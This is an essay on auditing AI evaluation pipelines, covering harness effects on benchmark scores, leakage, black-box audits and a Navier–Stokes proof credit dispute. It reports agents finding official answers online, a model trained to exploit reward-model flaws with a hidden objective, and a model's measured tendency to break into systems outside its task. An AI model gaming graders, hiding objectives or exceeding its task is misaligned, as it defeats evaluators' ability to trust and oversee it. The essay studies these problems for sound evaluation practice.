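# Auditing the Whole Pipeline Rather Than the Final Output in AI Evaluation

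## What lies between an AI model and its evaluation score?

An AI evaluation tests an artificial intelligence system by giving it an input and applying a rule to judge its output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of these tests, and its result is usually a percentage. Companies cite these percentages when they announce new models, and researchers use them to track the field's progress.

The model is one exact version of a trained network, and on its own it turns text into more text. An evaluation adds the instructions before the question, the software that carries out the model's commands, the computer on which they run, and the rule for marking the answer. Each of these can change the score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes this whole pipeline as an instrument and counts the prompt format and run settings as part of what the instrument measures.

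### A multiple-choice test

GPQA-Diamond is about as simple as such a pipeline gets. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, reviewed 139 model releases from 2025 and found that it was one of the few benchmarks in widespread use. It is still a good example, even though the best models now score so high that it hardly separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, calls it "clearly saturated".

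The questions and answers are the same for every evaluator, but each evaluator must choose a template (the wording around each question) and decide on a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request and that the user usually never sees). The evaluator also sets the temperature, a number that controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. Epoch AI compared four common implementations and found that no two matched on all three.

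| Implementation | Template | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer, then "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line in a fixed format | Depends on the model: one line, a long text or nothing | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Question and options first, then a request for a letter | None | 1.0 |
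| Groq's openbench | Like simple-evals, without the request for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

(An API is the interface through which a program calls a model over a network.)

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about twelve questions out of 198. The differences were not statistically significant. A score of 77% on a test of this length has a standard error of roughly three points from the number of questions alone, and repeat runs of a single implementation varied over the same range. The wording could still matter, since so short a test would probably miss a real effect of two or three points.

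In a second comparison, Epoch AI compared the published GPQA-Diamond scores of one leading model from each of eight developers with its own runs, and found no significant difference for any of them. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's run. On a test like this, knowing which model was tested is nearly enough to interpret the score, provided the company serving the model does so without faults.

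### One coding task from start to verdict

Much more happens when the system under test is an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools. In an example task from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent must fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, has 500 tasks of this kind, each built from a real bug report in an open-source Python project.

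The benchmark maker chooses the task text and supplies the code. The evaluator, whoever runs the benchmark, writes a prompt around the task text. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* set-up, the prompt lists the tools and the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It also includes an instruction not to change the tests. Without that instruction, an agent might reasonably rename a function and then fail tests that still use the old name.

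The evaluator also builds the environment the test runs in, which comprises the virtual machine, files, network access and time limits. Epoch AI uses a bare Linux container with no network. It deletes all project history after the date of the bug report, because that history contains the human programmers' fix. Sixteen of the 500 tasks don't run reliably on its machines, so its scores are based on the other 484.

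A harness is the software that builds a model's input, gives it tools, handles retries and memory, and controls when it stops. Many papers call it a scaffold. In the name "lm-evaluation-harness", however, "harness" means software that runs a whole suite of tests and adds up the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) names four parts that every harness needs: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and control mechanisms that check and contain what the agent does. The harness may come from the model's developer, as OpenAI's Codex does, or from the benchmark maker, the evaluator or another company.

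Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what Codex assembles before the model reaches the task:

- Instructions written for that particular model, which ship with the harness unless the user's configuration replaces them.
- A tool list, with a command shell from Codex, web search from OpenAI's server and anything the user has plugged in.
- Messages about which folders the agent may write to, the user's own standing instructions, and the current working directory.
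- The request itself, at the very end.

OpenAI's server orders these items and controls the content of the system message. Someone who reads only the finished code sees none of this hidden context, a term for anything that reaches the model but that a reader of its output cannot see, such as system prompts, stored memory, retrieved pages or earlier reasoning.

The harness then calls the model. The developer fixed the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) long before this point. The company serving the model, which for open models is often not the developer, controls the hardware and software that run it. The evaluator sets the temperature and the amount of reasoning, or accepts the defaults. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to read the login file. If it's a tool call, the harness runs the command in the environment, adds the result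 to the prompt, and calls the model again with the full text. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times in one task.

The text may eventually outgrow the context window, the most a model can take in and produce in a single call. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted summary that anyone reading the log can't decipher. Simpler harnesses drop the oldest text. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may finish a long task when its harness can retrieve old material, but fail the same task under plain truncation because an early observation has been lost.

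When the model writes a malformed command, mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness, adds an error message to the conversation and continues (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). It does the same when a command runs too long. Zhu and colleagues note that a strict harness records a failed tool call over a stray comma, while a permissive one repairs the call and continues. The evaluator also has a retry policy for faults on the serving company's side. In one experiment, Epoch AI retried a question up to three times after an error and marked it wrong if the error persisted, which is harsher than its usual practice of resolving errors before it reports a score.

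The run ends when the agent submits its work or hits a limit on cost or steps. In the version of the test from EvalScope, a software package for running evaluations, the agent prints a fixed marker and then its patch, the list of changes it made to the files. A grader, which can be tests, rules, people or a second model, then turns the output into a score. SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests from the original project, and a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

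The pass rate is the share of tasks for which the grader accepts the model's work. The solve rate counts only the accepted tasks that the model completed without cheating, so a patch copied from the project's later history would count towards the pass rate but not the solve rate. Distinguishing the two usually requires the transcript, which is the step-by-step record of inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. In its example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

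### The score as a function

All of this fits on one line:

score = *f*(*M*, *H*, *C*, *E*, *G*, *K*)

Here *M* is the model version, *H* the harness, *C* the context, *E* the environment, *G* the grader and *K* the selection of runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a tighter version for a single attempt. It defines a harness *h* as three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the model's action and records the result, and one ends the run. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*) of model and harness. Its run on task *x* produces a trajectory *τ*, every step in order, and the grader assigns *Y* = *R*ₓ(*τ*), a number between 0 and 1. In this definition the harness builds the context, but a separate *C* is still useful because a user's files, stored memory or the server's system message can change while the harness stays the same.

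The choice of *k*, the number of attempts counted, can change an agent's score substantially. Agents' results vary between attempts, so an evaluator runs several and has to choose what to report. Anthropic describes two common measures: pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds on 75% of single attempts, then over three independent attempts its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. An evaluator could therefore accurately report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same agent, depending on the measure.

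Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance out of a model. It changes several of these terms at once, for instance through a better harness, a larger token budget or more attempts.

A reader also cannot correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the same change of harness can affect different models by different amounts. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) expect a harness that makes the agent check its own work to help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

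The published score usually names only *M*. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard practice as reporting a single number for each pairing of model and benchmark, which readers then credit to the model. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified figures differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which figure to cite. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the version label on the official one had changed in the meantime. Even *M* can be ambiguous, since a company can point an old model name at a new version without announcing it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi lacked a provenance record, which documents the model, harness, context, environment and grader that produced a result, and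 how many attempts were made.

### Three readings of one number

A reader can take "80% on SWE-bench Verified" as a fact about the model, about the model in one particular harness, or about the product people use.

A score can be attributed to the model only if it comes from a controlled comparison. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, which holds air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that two wings differ only in shape, and does not try to reproduce a real flight. The maintainers of SWE-bench run a similar comparison. Their full leaderboard accepts systems of any design, while a "bash only" version runs every model in mini-SWE-agent with a plain command line. This ranks the models more fairly, but it still ranks them by how they perform inside mini-SWE-agent. The maintainers warn that results from its 1.x and 2.x releases are not necessarily comparable. The older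 releases extracted the model's commands from its text, while the newer ones use a structured format for tool calls, and the temperature setting also changed.

Treating the score as a property of the model and harness together requires the fewest assumptions, because the evaluation ran them as a pair. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, says that SWE-bench evaluates both at once. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) reflects this in its design by pairing nine models with five harnesses and reporting on the 45 resulting systems.

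The product also differs from the system tested in an evaluation, because it has its own system prompt, its users' files and memories, and a harness that its developer keeps revising. Anthropic advises that the agent in a test should work roughly as it does in production, and the difference can matter for safety as well as for skill. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's measured tendency to break into computer systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and system prompt. This figure comes from one test that OpenAI itself reported, but it shows that a rate measured in a research set-up can be a poor estimate for the product, even if it is a useful warning about the model.

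### Judging the output or auditing the pipeline

Output-only evaluation judges a system solely by its final answers or the final state of its environment. *InfoOrgBench*, for example, has agents sort scattered records into folders, then scores the final file paths and contents regardless of how the agent produced them. A pipeline audit also inspects the components and intermediate steps that produced the outputs. For the login task, output-only evaluation checks only whether the tests pass. An auditor would also want to know which model version ran, what its system prompt contained, whether the container had network access, whether the agent found the fix or copied it, and how many attempts the evaluator discarded.

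Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. It also does not take any score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation in detail and read some transcripts. These practices are compatible because the grader can ignore the path as long as the person who vouches for the grader looks at it. But Anthropic lists manual review of transcripts as slow, hard to scale and uneven in coverage, so an evaluator needs some way to tell which claims call for it.

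## When is the final output enough evidence, and when is it not?

One way to decide is to imagine that the same output came from something else, such as a different model, a person helping behind the scenes, or a copied answer key. If the claim would still be true, the evaluator can judge it from the output alone. Otherwise, the evaluator also needs to know how the output was produced.

The argument behind this runs as follows:

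1. An output is evidence for a claim only if the output would be less likely were the claim false.
2. On any finite test, different processes can produce identical outputs.
3. Some claims are only about outputs the evaluator already has. They stay true whichever process produced those outputs.
4. Other claims are about the process, or about outputs nobody has seen yet. Two processes with identical test results can differ on both.
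5. So an independent check of the outputs is enough for a claim about those outputs. For a claim about the process or about unseen outputs, the evaluator must also rule out any plausible process that would give the same results and make the claim false.

Evaluators need to inspect only the parts of the pipeline that are relevant to their concern. For example, an evaluator who worries that an agent copied a bug fix needs the transcript and the network settings, but can usually ignore the sampling temperature.

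A machine-checked proof is the clearest case in which the final output is enough evidence. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, and a proof that passes is valid regardless of who or what wrote it. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one they set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. They can do that by reading the statement, without knowing where the proof came from.

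The final decisions can also be enough to measure a gap between groups. Suppose a bank's system decided 10,000 loan applications last year and approved 60% of the men and 42% of the women. An auditor with all the decisions can report that gap without knowing whether a neural network or a spreadsheet made them. This doesn't show that sex caused the gap, since the men may have had higher incomes. The auditor can test for that without looking inside the system, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, but this requires control over the inputs as well as access to the outputs.

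### Same answers, different processes

The second premise is easy to prove. If a system *f* answers a test with questions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, we can build a system *g* that looks up *f*'s answers to those questions in a table and returns nonsense for any other question. The two systems get the same score on this test, however large *n* is.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the idea much further by imagining a machine that can hold a typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation that two parties could type in that time and kept those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one, and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and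 it repeats this process for each later reply. The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person, yet Block thinks it has about as much intelligence as a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 100 words, against roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block answers this objection by saying that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. But the practical limit matters to an evaluator. Because no model can have memorised every possible conversation, long and unpredictable questioning rules out pure lookup, whereas a test of 198 published science questions does not, since a model could easily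 have memorised the answers.

Ben-Yami made a different objection in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreeing that the machine lacks intelligence but attributing this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, a behaviourist can still hold that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. The objection is of little help to an evaluator, because Block and Ben-Yami are arguing about everything a system would say in any circumstances, and an evaluator has only a few hundred answers.

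Another possible objection is that sensible replies must come from some intelligent source. Block accepts this but attributes the intelligence to the programmers. An evaluator faces the same problem when a model returns an answer that somebody else worked out.

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is the standard real example. He tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof, and in 1904 an expert commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans had been responding to tiny movements that people unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst discovered this by controlling what information reached the horse, without access to its inner workings. Evaluators can often do the same with AI systems, for example by cutting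 off network access or writing new questions.

### How a possible leak weakens a pass

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much a copied answer matters. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can solve a certain kind of problem. An able model passes a test question 90% of the time, an unable one guesses correctly 5% of the time, and any model that has seen the answer always passes. If *L* is the chance that the answer leaked, then:

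P(pass | able) = 0.9(1 − *L*) + *L*

P(pass | unable) = 0.05(1 − *L*) + *L*

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two numbers. The starting odds here are even, so the new odds equal the ratio.

| Chance of a leak | Able model passes | Unable model passes | Ratio | Chance the model is able, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 14.5% | 6.3 | 86% |
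| 30% | 93% | 33.5% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 50% | 95% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a 10% chance of a leak nearly triples the rate at which models that lack the ability pass. In the table's 30% row, an audit that rules out a leak raises the evaluator's confidence from 74% to 95% without rerunning the test.

More questions may not help. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the whole answer file leaked, and the model answers all ten questions correctly. The evaluator should be only 64% confident that the model is able, less than after a single pass. An able model without the file gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a model with the file always does, so a perfect score raises the chance of a leak from 30% to 71%. Ten questions written after the model's training ended would be far better evidence than ten more from the same file.

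None of this applies if the claim is just that the answer is correct and anyone can check it.

### Four kinds of claim that need more than the output

**Attribution** is the claim that a particular model produced the result, which can be hard to establish from the output alone. In First Proof, mathematicians tested AI systems on ten unpublished lemmas. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved two of them in the organisers' own tests, and a week of outside attempts with more elaborate harnesses added only one more. Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. They may have had better unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians, and any of these could have produced the same proofs. Google did publish an account of its method. The rules barred human mathematical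 input, but the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that some submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked.

A **comparison**, such as "model A is better than model B", requires attributing each result to its model, plus some assurance that nothing else differed. For example, it would be unfair to count the best of three attempts for one model and a single attempt for the other. First Proof has the same weakness when used to rank models. Eight against three is a big gap, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to the models.

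**Generalisation** is the claim that the system will do as well elsewhere. The horse Clever Hans passed hundreds of tests but failed as soon as the questioner stood behind a screen. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* objects to the misleading use of specific mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning. Evidence for generalisation has to include the tasks the system failed and how the tasks it attempted were chosen.

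**Absence** is the claim that a system cannot or will not do something. It is usually the hardest claim to support, because no number of clean outputs proves it and a single bad one can refute it. If 300 independent runs show no bad behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A product that handles a million similar requests a day could still misbehave nearly 10,000 times a day. The 1% limit applies only if requests resemble those in the test and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

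A finding that AI cannot do a task also depends on how its abilities were elicited. Someone who saw only the public attempts on First Proof might have concluded that seven of the ten lemmas were beyond current AI, but the companies' results would have proved them wrong.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force, together with a version in Lean. These settle the mathematics, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on what OpenAI's system had read beforehand.

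Who deserves credit is a separate question. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with the help of several AI models. Both efforts drew heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved blowup under a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Quanta Magazine describes their method as an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth, as the prize problem requires it to be.

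The dates are close together:

- **15 August 2026:** Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. A week later they have a proof that Lean accepts.
- **28 August:** OpenAI begins training a new internal model.
- **1 September:** OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets the new model to work on all the open ones.
- **5 September:** Its agents find the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The Lean version takes another 17 hours.
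- **6 September:** OpenAI contacts the pair and offers a joint announcement.
- **7 and 8 September:** The pair publish just before midnight, and OpenAI follows the next morning.

Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer to that question. Buckmaster was also suspicious of the approach. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster thinks almost nobody else was using a smooth force. Buckmaster says "I am not accusing anyone of anything" and has called for an independent investigation.

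OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public. It says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force, so its agents could have reached the forced version without a tip. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem, but its own Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force. It also says the proofs differ significantly, though Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different.

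OpenAI said on 8 September that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The next evening, Smithsonian Magazine reports, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough, the period that matters most. But the pair had worked on the project for most of a year, and OpenAI did not mention earlier sessions or Alpöge's use of its products in the second statement.

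OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders cannot establish this from the proof. Odd details shared by the two sides' proofs would suggest copying. Differences between the proofs are weaker evidence against it, because training on a draft could steer a model towards a promising strategy without leaving recognisable text in its proof. Better evidence would be dated records of the training data, along with the prompts, the agents' messages and the stored copy of the internet that the agents could read. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would provide part of this evidence. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, frames the practical question for other researchers as whether they can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work.

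Even if nothing leaked, "a model solved Navier–Stokes" leaves out much of what OpenAI describes. The rumour led the company to try. Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem, and staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex to combine the best ideas from different groups, and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the Lean version. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and OpenAI estimated, according to Live Science, that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The model, the harness and the context in the formula for a score all changed during the run. The accurate claim is that OpenAI's staff and system solved the problem together, and the system found the proof.

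Outsiders also cannot rerun the attempt, because the model is not public. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written after a survey that drew more than 600 replies, an advisory group of mathematicians asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If companies do publish such results, the group wants them to name the model and release the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants them to explain how AI came to be used on each problem and, when they release many results at once, to report how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. The prompts and reasoning can help readers judge attribution, and the number of failures can help them judge generalisation.

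OpenAI drew on this advice for its next batch of results, on 6 October. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on attempted problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The announcement doesn't mention prompts.

### The argument over black-box audits

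The literature on auditing AI systems for safety and fairness contains a similar disagreement. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the early and still standard case against relying on this kind of access. The auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and can easily miss rare failures. The auditor also cannot study the system's components separately. When the system refuses a harmful request, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a filter is much easier to remove.

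Casper and colleagues argue for two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal calculations. It lets an auditor search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, or train the model a little further to see whether a capability that seems absent is only dormant. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Both are most useful for checking claims that a model lacks a capability or flaw, because queries provide the weakest evidence for those claims.

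An experiment at Anthropic later gave this some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic raters that score models during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed, but with only one such team, the failure may have been due to bad luck or less skill. The successful teams also benefited from searching the training data, so the result doesn't show how much access to the weights alone helped.

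There is still a good case for output-only tests. Anyone who can buy access to a product can run them, including journalists and researchers whom the developer would never invite in. They are cheap to repeat when the product changes. The weights also stay with the developer, so a careless auditor can't leak them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the method works on any kind of model and yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited, and concludes that black-box access is the least an auditor should accept. It also describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the auditor queries the product the way people use it.

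Another advantage of output-only tests is that they give no credit for a process that merely looks good. If a grader rewards careful-sounding reasoning, developers have an incentive to train models to produce it, whether or not it has much to do with the answer. A test of the final patch creates no such incentive, though evaluators still have to check for copied patches.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be the minimum an auditor needs and still be too little for some audits. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can measure how often a deployed system turns down women by querying it, but query results are poor evidence that a model has no dangerous capability.

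The weights are also only one part of the pipeline. They would do little to settle the Navier–Stokes dispute, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights which drafts it trained on. An evaluator who never sees the weights can still choose the harness, write the system prompt, block network access and keep every transcript. For many comparisons between models, that control matters more than inspecting the weights.

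## How much does the harness change a score?

Researchers who keep a model fixed and change only its harness have found score differences ranging from undetectable to more than 70 points. The largest gaps occur when the harness lacks something the task requires or the model cannot work with the harness's tools. A strong model's scores usually differ by a few points between widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, and chance could explain much of that difference.

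### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested this by running GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses of their own:

- **Minimal:** sends the model its whole history at every step, never retries a failed tool call and never checks the work.
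- **Improved:** summarises old steps, retrieves the relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries calls that fail for temporary reasons.
- **Full:** also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return the agent to an earlier state.

Each model had 50 steps per task and ran the whole set twice in each harness. The scores below are the averages of the two runs, in percent.

| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
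|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| **Harness variance** | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Harness variance (HV) is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses. For example, GLM-5.1 averages 58.2 across three harnesses. Its scores are 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that average, so its HV, the mean of the squared differences, is 29.56. Model variance (MV) is the variance of different models' scores in one harness. Both are in squared percentage points.

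Average HV = (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3 = 18.48

Average MV = (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3 = 2.37

HV / MV = 7.8

Both averages include the interaction, the part of a score that comes from how well a particular model and harness work together. GLM-5.1 averaged 58.17 over the three harnesses, the full harness averaged 63.17 over the three models, and all nine scores averaged 58.11. If the model and harness effects just added together, GLM-5.1 in the full harness would have scored 58.17 + 63.17 − 58.11, or about 63.2. It scored 65.5, so about 2.3 points came from the interaction.

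If we count the interaction only once, the total variance of about 19 splits into 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction. Adding 1.8 to both the harness and model figures gives the 18.5 and 2.4 above. *MedicalHarness* reports its results this way, with a fourth part for variation between repeated runs.

These numbers depend heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked three models within a point of each other on a public coding leaderboard, and designed three harnesses to differ. Leaving out the minimal harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3, and adding a much weaker model would lower it further. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere.

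The grid also contains six ranking reversals out of a possible nine, where one model leads another in one harness and trails it in a second. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is a single task in one of the two runs. No model leads another by more than five points. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √20, or about 4.5 points, and a second run on the same tasks reduces that only a little. The grid is therefore weak evidence of which model is best in any harness, let alone of whether the order changes between harnesses.

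The evidence for the harness effect is much stronger, because all three models scored higher with the full harness than with the minimal one, by ten points on average. Judging by the logs, models probably scored lower with the minimal harness because agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke other tests. The full harness caught many failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work.

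### Gaps on public leaderboards

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, runs many agents on many benchmarks in one set-up. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000 in total.

On two of the benchmarks, they compared a specialised harness with a generalist one they had built to work on several benchmarks. The specialised harness was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of the coding benchmark, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24. Zhang and colleagues cite two large gaps from the public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised coding harness and 34% in the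 generalist one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Random error on 50 tasks is large, but not large enough to explain gaps of 34 points.

The leaderboard's best-known cost comparison is harder to interpret because the two agents differed in both model and harness. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 to test, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by only two points. This pair doesn't show how much of the ninefold cost difference is due to the harness.

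Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Agents that checked their answers with tools were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, though easier tasks may leave more room for checking. In eight cases on AssistantBench, another web benchmark, the agent found the official answer online.

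Some of the problems were in the harnesses themselves:

- The harness supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test cases among the examples it showed the model. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.
- AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank if they can't find an answer, but the harness told them to return an answer along with a marker for failure. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

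A gap between two harnesses can therefore be partly the effect of a bug.

Epoch AI found smaller but substantial gaps on SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI concluded that the harness had the largest effect of any part of the benchmark set-up, especially for weaker models. Public comparisons like these can't show which feature of a harness causes the gap, because the harnesses come from different teams and differ in many ways.

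### What happens when the context fills up

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) isolated a smaller change by switching one package of features on and off inside a single harness. Without the package, the harness kept the whole conversation in the context window and stopped the run when the conversation no longer fit. With the package, the harness shortened old tool results once the window was half full, prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command, and blocked or corrected a few predictable command errors.

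The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and Lewis deliberately gave it little room.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Context window (tokens) | Solved without the package | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |

The package raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 17 points with the same model weights. It also helped three other models without retuning. But with a context window of 262,144 tokens, which is closer to what current models offer, the two versions solved nearly the same number of tasks on both SWE-bench sets.

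The experiment shows what happens when a harness has no way to free up space, but not which of the three features helped most. Lewis also chose the settings using earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks, which may make the settings look better than they are. The gain in solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified is no longer statistically significant when the analysis treats each software project, rather than each task, as one observation and corrects for multiple tests.

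### Products that people use

Most users choose between finished harness products, and scores differ less between those. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven such harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for each finished part of a task. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, both open-source harnesses. No harness was best for every model.

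The method that gave 7.8 for Zhang and colleagues' grid also works for these results. The table shows what it gives for the eight strongest models, whose averages are between 65 and 71.

| | Harness | Model | Interaction | HV / MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
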